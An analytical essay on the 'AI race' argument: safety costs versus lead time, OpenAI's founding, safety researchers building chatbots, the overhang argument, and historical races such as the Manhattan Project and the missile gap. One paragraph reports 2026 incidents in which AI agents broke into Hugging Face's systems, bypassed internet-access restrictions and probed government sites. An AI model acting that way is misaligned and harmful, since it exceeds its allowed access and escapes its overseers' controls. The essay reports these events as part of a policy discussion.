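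Alexander and the writer Rohit Krishnan disagree about how much safety measures would shorten the lead. Alexander estimates that testing models for dangerous abilities would cost a company about $25 million, against perhaps $25 billion or more to train a future model. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the real cost to about 1% of the cost of training. He adds another 1% for future rules, and the combined 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is equivalent to a lead of one to two years, that reduction would shorten the lead by three to six days.

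In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan replies that such figures leave out most of the delay that safety rules cause. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. If safety rules cost ten times what Alexander estimates, the same arithmetic gives a loss of one to two months. If a review holds up a release for three months, the developer loses all three months, however little money the review costs. Krishnan does not measure how much rules slow AI companies, so neither estimate is secure. He also warns that the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly, so its present lack of interest in superintelligence may not last.

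Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's individual points, including the importance of chip controls, but thinks whether the race argument is sound depends on how fast AI improves and what the loser loses. If AI is a useful but ordinary technology, the country that comes second ends up like Europe, which he considers tolerable. If AI becomes something like a god, losing the race is permanent. The race argument is sound only if something close to the second case is true, and in that case losing control of the AI would also be permanent.

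## Did the race argument lead careful researchers to speed AI up?

The race argument helped persuade people who feared AI to found OpenAI, and they made the argument in emails at the time. Its influence on later AI development is harder to establish. Many of the people who built the first large language models and useful chatbots had entered the field to make AI safe, but they often gave reasons other than the race for their work. Some wanted stronger models to study, and others thought that progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later.

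### From early warnings to OpenAI

Some of the first people to warn about AGI also wanted to build it. Shane Legg gave talks on the danger before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that anyone could align ordinary neural networks. The researcher Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that, as he understands it, MIRI took this as a reason to try to build a safer kind of AGI itself.

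Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was coming anyway it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces Altman's email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

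Altman then wrote a fuller plan, which appears in an exhibit indexed by Tech Emails. Its mission was to create "the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment. He wanted a small elite team and five people in charge, including himself and Musk. Musk agreed to all of it, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. In November, emails released by OpenAI show, Altman added a requirement that the board consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

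The founders wrote these emails before they had anything to defend, so the emails are good evidence of what they were thinking. In his first email, Altman relied on two premises of the race argument, that somebody will build AGI whatever we do and that the world would be better off if we did it. He didn't ask whether a second laboratory would make Google hurry. The safeguard he proposed in November limited what OpenAI could release, but not how fast it could build.

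Musk gave a different account in court in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, after Musk accused him of not taking the risks seriously (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI and recalling a conversation from 11 years earlier, so his testimony is weaker evidence than the emails, but it fits what he wrote at the time. In 2016 he worried that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". He later argued that OpenAI, which was founded as a nonprofit, should join his car company, Tesla, because nothing else could hope to rival Google. Even with Tesla, he wrote, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

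### How safety researchers came to build chatbots

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He describes a community that planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He argues that this plan ruled out very little, because people could nearly always imagine a future in which their project helped alignment more than capabilities. He objects that people who feared a race did much to start one, and that their colleagues almost never challenged them, though he doesn't claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world. His evidence is a mix of books and papers, his own memories, and inferences about other people's motives.

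Much of the story concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He believed the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people judging its actions. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such judgments were too expensive to train on. He wanted to show it could be done, and then work on the cases where people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

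Christiano's manager was Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up its first language model, GPT-1, to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that his team struggled to make language models follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Hao and Mallaby published these quotations in books, so it is fairly certain that safety researchers gave safety as a reason for scaling.

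Ngo also believes that Amodei scaled up GPT-3, using 10,000 graphics processors, partly to increase OpenAI's lead over China. That would be the national version of the race argument, but Ngo describes this only as his "understanding" and cites no document. He says Christiano opposed the push for scale inside OpenAI, and Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2. So not all of OpenAI's alignment researchers accepted the case for larger models.

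Ngo has withdrawn his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even his team's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as developers add data and computing power. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed publishing the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publication. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's wishes from Amodei's position as the senior author. Elsewhere in the essay, he still treats the paper's release as a sign that Amodei had no coherent plan, but it isn't evidence of that if Amodei opposed publication.

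In 2021 John Schulman's team at OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. An OpenAI researcher who commented on the essay remembers telling everyone involved that this was a bad argument, which supports Ngo's memory that people were making it. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Ngo believes that ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, reused much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

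The evidence is thinnest for ChatGPT, although no other launch did as much to bring money into AI. Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified releasing it, or whether they justified it in terms of safety. He expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. This is a guess, but if he is right, the race argument contributed to the most important step in speeding AI up.

Irving, a safety researcher, led much of DeepMind's early work on large language models and chatbots. When he moved there from OpenAI, the senior scientists thought that an AGI would need something like a body and paid little attention to GPT-2. According to Mallaby, Irving changed their minds. He knew that OpenAI had built far larger models, and although he couldn't say so, he warned his new colleagues that they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.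 He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis later said that he hadn't expected the method to work, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo recalls that he and other DeepMind researchers had already used human feedback to train characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions, so Irving didn't introduce the method there.

It is less clear why people at DeepMind thought this was safe. Ngo recalls colleagues saying that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning. He thinks they were rationalising, because safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all later added reinforcement learning to their language models. This inference is weak. Adding a little reinforcement learning to a model that has learned from human writing may be much less dangerous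 than training an agent that way from the start, so someone could sincerely prefer it.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave a reason for working with the most capable models. Researchers had once had an excuse for studying alignment only indirectly, because no capable general-purpose AI existed. Now that large language models existed, Anthropic wrote, "we think it's time to tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing an assistant so that they could train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, rather than making an existing one safer. He sees the same mixture of invention and safety training in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with RLHF*, which Anthropic published while OpenAI and DeepMind were doing very similar work.

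Ngo says that Anthropic's staff also talk about beating OpenAI or China. He replies that Amodei helped create the rival he now says he has to beat, because Amodei led so much of OpenAI's early scaling.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused room for progress. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, spare computing power builds up, and whoever uses it could make a sudden jump. Using it steadily now would leave less to build up. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the idea as early as 2008, but Ngo says people later turned it into a reason to make progress quickly.

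Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that without it people would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later. He would also prefer that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending can rise faster from a low level. He expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work when they have systems that are close to being dangerous, and he wants that period to last longer.

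A simple example shows how the argument can work. Suppose that the best AI the world's chips allow starts at zero and improves by half a unit a year, and that the critical period for safety research is between 3 and 4 units. If developers always use all the available chips, they reach this period after six years and spend two years in it. If they instead wait eight years and then improve their AI by two units a year, they reach it after nine and a half years and pass through it in six months. Waiting postpones the danger by three and a half years but removes three-quarters of the time for the most useful research.

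The example assumes that early progress doesn't speed up improvements in chips. If early success attracts enough money to make chips improve by one unit a year, the developers who didn't wait reach the critical period after three years and spend one year in it. At two units a year, they reach it after 18 months and spend six months in it, the same as if they had waited. In that case, they have brought the danger forward by eight years without gaining any time in the critical period.

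Ngo thinks something like this happened. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He complains that people used the argument to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to, and assumed that something else would hold progress back later. He recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more of the hardware that was supposed to be scarce.

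Ngo's "final nail" is that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone, in which case hardware wouldn't hold it back. A commenter objected that self-improvement would still be slower with fewer chips. Another answered that the fastest self-improvement now seems likely to come within two or three years, when investment in chips is rising most steeply, so the attempt to use up the overhang was about as badly timed as it could be. The defender of the argument had already conceded that impressive AI can attract more spending on hardware, and hadn't worked out how much that matters.

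Other readers had changed their minds. One had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, but now thinks that delaying the boom in language models by four years wouldn't have made later progress much faster. Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, said that in retrospect the overhang arguments were bad or half-baked. The argument is coherent, as the example shows, but it holds only if hardware grows at about the same rate whatever AI developers do, and the investment boom is strong evidence against that.

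### Did human feedback make the difference?

Christiano denies that RLHF did much to speed AI up. He wrote in January 2023 that developers can do nearly as well by training a model to imitate good examples of what they want it to write. He also thought other people would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable, and that safety researchers were too few to account for much of the progress in capabilities.

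Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT. He argued under Christiano's post that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano disagreed. ChatGPT was a free chatbot that anyone could use, whereas OpenAI had offered earlier models mainly to developers, and the public hadn't noticed how good they had become. He thought a version trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

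Ngo answers with one of OpenAI's own experiments. The people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier model, preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those from a model with 175 billion that hadn't had RLHF. The smaller model had less than a hundredth as many parameters, so the effect of RLHF seems huge. But Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model on its raters' preferences, so it had learned to please those particular people. Ngo first said that this didn't change his point much, then accepted that it could greatly reduce the estimated effect.

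Two other comparisons have similar problems. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, and Christiano found the difference between them real but modest. But the older model's training included outputs that reviewers had rated highly, so it also benefited from human feedback. Habryka and Ngo both point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Ngo states as fact that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF on it, but Habryka's original comment presented this as a guess by the writer Gwern, and Habryka said his conclusion depended on it.

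Human feedback probably helped make chatbots pleasant enough for a mass market, as Hassabis also thought. None of these comparisons shows what would have happened if OpenAI had released a free chatbot trained only by imitation.

### Would someone else have done it?

Even if RLHF was essential, someone else might soon have developed it. Christiano thinks Schulman's team would have used RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would help to commercialise AI. He added that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people.

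The strongest part of the case against "someone else will do it" concerns the researchers' combined effect. Alignment researchers helped build the early chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. If each went ahead because the others would, they could all have predicted the others' choices correctly and still have caused an outcome none of them wanted. Imagining the race with only one researcher missing doesn't show what it would have been like without all of them.

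The main ingredients of modern chatbots didn't all come from alignment researchers. Google researchers with no connection to alignment introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI, which introduced the method of first training a transformer to predict text, also had no relation to alignment. Google, Facebook and many universities would have kept working on AI regardless. They would plausibly have built similar chatbots later, but people disagree about how much later.

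Nobody has measured the delay, though several people have guessed.

| Who made the guess | What would have been missing | Effect of having it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI a few days sooner |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI one to four weeks sooner |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | About $10 billion more investment in AI |
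| A commenter on Ngo's essay | The whole AI safety community's contribution | Progress two to four years sooner at most |

The small figures and the large one could all be correct, because they estimate what would have happened without different things. Christiano guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent for about four years, and 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it. Christiano then said he was probably happy to accept the figure. Habryka thought this money would do three to five times as much to bring AGI closer as ordinary investment. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he learned it had reached about 100 million monthly users in two months.

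Better evidence could come from ideas that careful people kept to themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Someone who writes under the name Janus knew about it more than a year before it became common and, as Ngo understands it, didn't publicise it for fear of speeding AI up. A researcher who had pressed the research group EleutherAI to keep the method quiet now isn't sure this made any difference, or that he would do it again. In early 2023 an alignment group in Prague also decided not to write up several ideas for making language models more capable, including giving them space to think. Other people developed such ideas anyway. This suggests one group's silence doesn't stop an idea for long, but a year's delay is much more than the few days Christiano attributed to his own work.

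Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, and held it back because it was afraid of accelerating the race. One commenter wanted to hear this from someone with less of a stake, but Ngo accepts it and gives Anthropic credit. Anyone at Anthropic who believed that restraint achieves nothing could take the launch of ChatGPT as proof, but OpenAI, which went first, was also full of people worried about AI.

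### The replies from inside the companies

Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, published a partial defence of OpenAI, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, before ChatGPT came out. It listed five beliefs about the company that he considered mistaken, including that OpenAI wasn't aware of the risks of race dynamics and that its leaders dismissed existential risk. Hilton disclosed that he was an employee and that Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft. A critic replied that, whatever he intended, the post had much the same effect as safetywashing, or making a company's ordinary business seem like safety work. Hilton may well have been right about what OpenAI's leaders believed. But if they understood the danger of a race and built the systems anyway, his defence is compatible with Ngo's charge.

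Marks gave a more substantial reply in the comments on Ngo's essay. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and said he would have to change it if it had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that it had. He argued that many of the obvious faults of AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell. He also thought things could be much worse. He pointed out that current models mostly don't do the damage they could, and that they reason in text people can read. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck.

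Marks doesn't defend the race argument. He thinks helping a favourite AI company go faster is very unlikely to be the best option for someone who wants to improve the world, and he recommends several outside evaluators and research groups instead. His case for working at Anthropic is that safety research there is useful to every developer. He proposes to test this by asking whether he would be glad for all of them to know about the research, though he admits he has published less recently.

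In another reply, a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, who rejected most of Christiano's approach, had praised one of OpenAI's early papers on human feedback. The researchers had trained a model to summarise text and measured how far they could push the training before the summaries stopped improving. Yudkowsky liked that they had expected the method to break and checked when it did. Ngo called his praise a surprising piece of evidence, and said it moved him a bit towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

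Ngo makes a broader charge with an analogy to the First World War. He imagines people who see the war coming in 1905 and talk so vividly about modern weapons that the great powers set up new departments to develop them. Some of those who gave the warnings then join these departments, hoping to make the weapons more precise and spare civilians. The founding of OpenAI fits the first half of this story quite well, since Musk and Altman feared AGI and responded by trying to create it. Legg's case is less clear, because believing that a technology will be powerful can lead someone both to warn about it and to want to build it. One commenter noted that many early members of the community had hoped superintelligence would cure death, and thought they were still more excited than repelled by AI.

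Aschenbrenner is a disputed example. According to Ngo, Situational Awareness, the investment fund named after Aschenbrenner's essay series, has put $400 million into easing a bottleneck in chip production. Ngo counts this as safety people speeding AI up. Readers objected that Aschenbrenner openly wants the United States to go faster, so he isn't defeating his own purpose. Ngo answered that Aschenbrenner had belonged to OpenAI's safety community and seemed to think a race was coming anyway and ought to be as safe as possible. If so, the race argument may have changed his goals as well as his actions.

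Some readers thought the community had been right to help build AI. One argued that if everyone who feared AI had refused to build it, other companies would still have gone ahead, though more slowly, and their leaders wouldn't be warning the public or listening to outsiders. Ngo replied that when people say they care about the risk, that is poor evidence that the concern affects their decisions.

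### Can people who accept the argument change course?

In 2023 Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the downsides of releasing its systems outweighed the upsides. *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes a passage in which he names "accelerating an unsafe race" as one downside. He didn't say what would show that this had happened. The events of 2026 are a better test of whether the companies will slow down.

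Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge from a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the race argument part of the policy. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop when it is level with its rivals, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

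Both companies did pause some work later in the year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press then reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

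Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

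These events count against the strongest version of the "someone else will do it" argument, that no company can risk stopping for any reason. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the companies acted after their own systems had caused trouble, and they might have done so to protect themselves without changing their minds about the race. Amodei's essay is clearer evidence of a change, since he had led much of the early scaling and was now asking for a slower pace. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which Altman promised to match, and neither promised to slow down if the other didn't.

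## Can belief in a race create one?

A government or company that believes its rival is racing will usually speed up, and the rival may then speed up in response. People who argue for racing treat the rival's pace as fixed, but it may depend on ours.

### How the loop works

Suppose country A hears that country B has a secret project to build AGI, and the report is false. A starts a large project of its own, stops selling chips to B and tells its regulators not to interfere. B's officials know they have no secret project, so A's talk of a threat sounds to them like an excuse, and they conclude that A wants to dominate them. B then starts a project, and when A's spies discover it, A takes this as proof that the original report was right.

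In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. It is false at first, but people who hold it act in ways that make it true. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

Whether a rumour can start a race depends on what each side wants. Take the stag hunt described earlier, in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. If A thinks there is a probability $p$ that B will race, holding back is worth $3(1-p)$ to A on average, and racing is worth

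$$2(1-p) + p = 2 - p.$$

Racing is the better choice once $p$ is above one half. A rumour that raises A's estimate from 40% to 60% therefore changes A's decision, although nothing about B has changed. If B reasons the same way, both race, each turns out to be right about the other, and each gets 1 instead of 3. In a prisoner's dilemma the rumour makes no difference, because A would race at any value of $p$.

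Countries can also respond by degrees. Suppose each side matches half of any increase it sees in the other's effort, and A hears a false report that B has added 100 units. A adds 50, B adds 25, A adds another 12.5, and the increases shrink until A has added about 67 units in total and B about 33. If each side instead adds 1.2 units for every unit it sees, each increase is larger than the last until one side runs out of money. In the milder case, correcting the false report would eventually undo the damage if both sides cut back as readily as they built up, but they may not, because large programmes acquire staff, contractors and political defenders.

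### Did the belief cause the race, or was it already true?

If country A believes it is in a race with country B, and B is later moving fast, A may have correctly spotted a race or helped to start one. B's current speed fits both explanations. Timing is better evidence, because if B's project was well under way before A did anything, A's belief didn't cause it, though it may have led B to spend more. Records of what B's officials told each other also help, since officials who are reacting to A will discuss A, while officials with their own reasons for the project will discuss factories, pensions or the army.

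The best evidence on whether belief in a race created it would come from one side slowing down where the other could see it. If the other side also slowed, it had been reacting to the first. If it kept going, it either had its own reasons or didn't believe what it saw. Governments rarely run this test, because the people who think the other side would keep going consider it reckless.

### The same game under two names

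Psychologists have tested a small part of the loop in the laboratory. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. They told some students it was the "Community Game" and others it was the "Wall Street Game". The rules and payoffs were identical, but about two thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game.

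Dormitory advisers had picked some students as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect, but these reputations did not predict what the students did. The advisers had also expected the game's name to matter much less than it did. Liberman and colleagues found a similar pattern with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions. Both samples were small.

The name might have made people want to cooperate, or it might have changed what they expected the other player to do. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues separated these explanations in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). They again found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when only one player could choose freely or when the players moved one after the other. Dreber and colleagues reported in 2013 that social labels made no difference when one person decided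 how to divide money with another who had no say. So the name seems to work mainly by changing what people expect of each other, which is also how the loop works.

A laboratory effect of this size doesn't show how much the phrase "AI race" changes what a company or a state does. The students had little to lose and knew almost nothing about their partners beyond what the experimenter had told them. A government has intelligence agencies, advisers who disagree with each other and a long history with its rival. It can also talk to its rival, which the students couldn't do. The effect disappeared when players took turns, which suggests that a label matters less to people who can see what the other side has done.

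But one difference points the other way. Liberman and colleagues fixed the payoffs and told everyone what they were. In AI, people disagree about whether a modest commercial advantage, permanent power or extinction is at stake, so calling the situation a race may change what they think they could win or lose as well as what they expect others to do.

### The German bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, partly because it feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out not to be racing. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) lists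 the fear of a German bomb among the reasons the United States went ahead.

Germany had a uranium project, but its army gave up control of it in 1942 after concluding that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. A small effort to build a reactor continued but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies learned how limited the project was in November 1944, when Alsos, an American scientific intelligence mission, captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

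Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he was gone by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later, so the wording may not be exact.

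Work at Los Alamos sped up after the original reason for it had gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested a bomb in July and used two against Japan in August. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first had been reasonable on the evidence available in 1939. Because of it, the Americans had built laboratories and factories and committed a very large budget, and by the time the fear proved unfounded, people had found other reasons to finish.

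The belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb helped start a race with the Soviet Union, though not with Germany. American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, largely to keep their results from the Germans. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the subject had vanished from Western journals, took this as a sign that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies were already reporting on the British and American work. Stalin approved a small project, turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and had a bomb in 1949. He might well have wanted one anyway.

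### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American policymakers began to fear that it was outpacing them, according to Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*. American intelligence estimates from 1957 and 1958 projected that the Soviets could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

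The missile gap actually favoured the United States. The Soviets had only about four launch sites for their first intercontinental missile, which was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The United States began to get usable photographs from spy satellites in August 1960. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no gap, which caused an uproar when newspapers reported it. A national intelligence estimate that September put Soviet strength at between 10 and 25 launchers, and the administration announced American superiority in October.

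In March 1961, after McNamara's remark but before the September estimate, Kennedy asked Congress to speed up missile production. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara did hold the Air Force to far fewer missiles than it wanted, so the better information had some effect. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to make up for his weakness by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. After the resulting crisis, the Soviets built intercontinental missiles in large numbers and overtook the American total around 1970.

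The missile gap fits the idea that belief in a race can create one more closely than the German case does. The Americans believed in a Soviet build-up that hadn't happened, built up their own forces, and later faced a real one. But the Soviets had several other motives, including their humiliation over Cuba, and historians disagree about how much the American build-up contributed. The case is also less clear because the Americans were partly responding to Khrushchev's boasts.

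About a year of satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not whether the model inside is improving itself. A false belief about a rival's AI might therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

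### Is the race with China a fiction?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the narrative of an AI race as a risk separate from an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. A company can skip a safety test because it fears a competitor that isn't trying to beat it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that research groups were already competing for scarce talent and that China had announced ambitious goals, and they didn't claim that the race talk was baseless. They wanted researchers to find ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on their work to argue that a race makes precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

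By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, arguing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of an American race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argued that the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke added that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders haven't made it a national priority. Some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway.

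Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that the fiction of a race could become self-fulfilling, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The first half of this loop, in which the belief shapes American policy, is well documented. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but came to worry about China in particular, and in October 2022 they restricted its access to chips. Axios, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, reported that every move by President Biden's senior officials "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

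There is much less evidence for the second half of the loop. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls push China to look for leverage, perhaps over Taiwan. That is escalation, but not a Chinese race to AGI. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's new AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This effect would fit the loop, but the evidence for it is one person's remark.

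Ó hÉigeartaigh's two claims are also in tension. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If China still isn't racing to AGI, eight or nine years of such talk haven't yet made it start. American companies may be a better example of belief in a race creating one, since fear of Google helped produce OpenAI, which then became a real competitor to Google.

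### Selling the race in Washington

Transformer describes how companies used claims about Chinese competition to get what they wanted from the American government. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The following year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

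Defence companies used the story to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

By then companies were also citing the race to argue against regulation. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including its call for looser copyright rules for training data.

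Companies have drawn opposite policies from the idea that America is in a race with China. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips so that America wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The idea of a race makes either policy sound patriotic without settling which company is right. A senior fellow at the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they attach the word "China" to it.

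Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines how people use the race to argue against safety rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight to win. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban said that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

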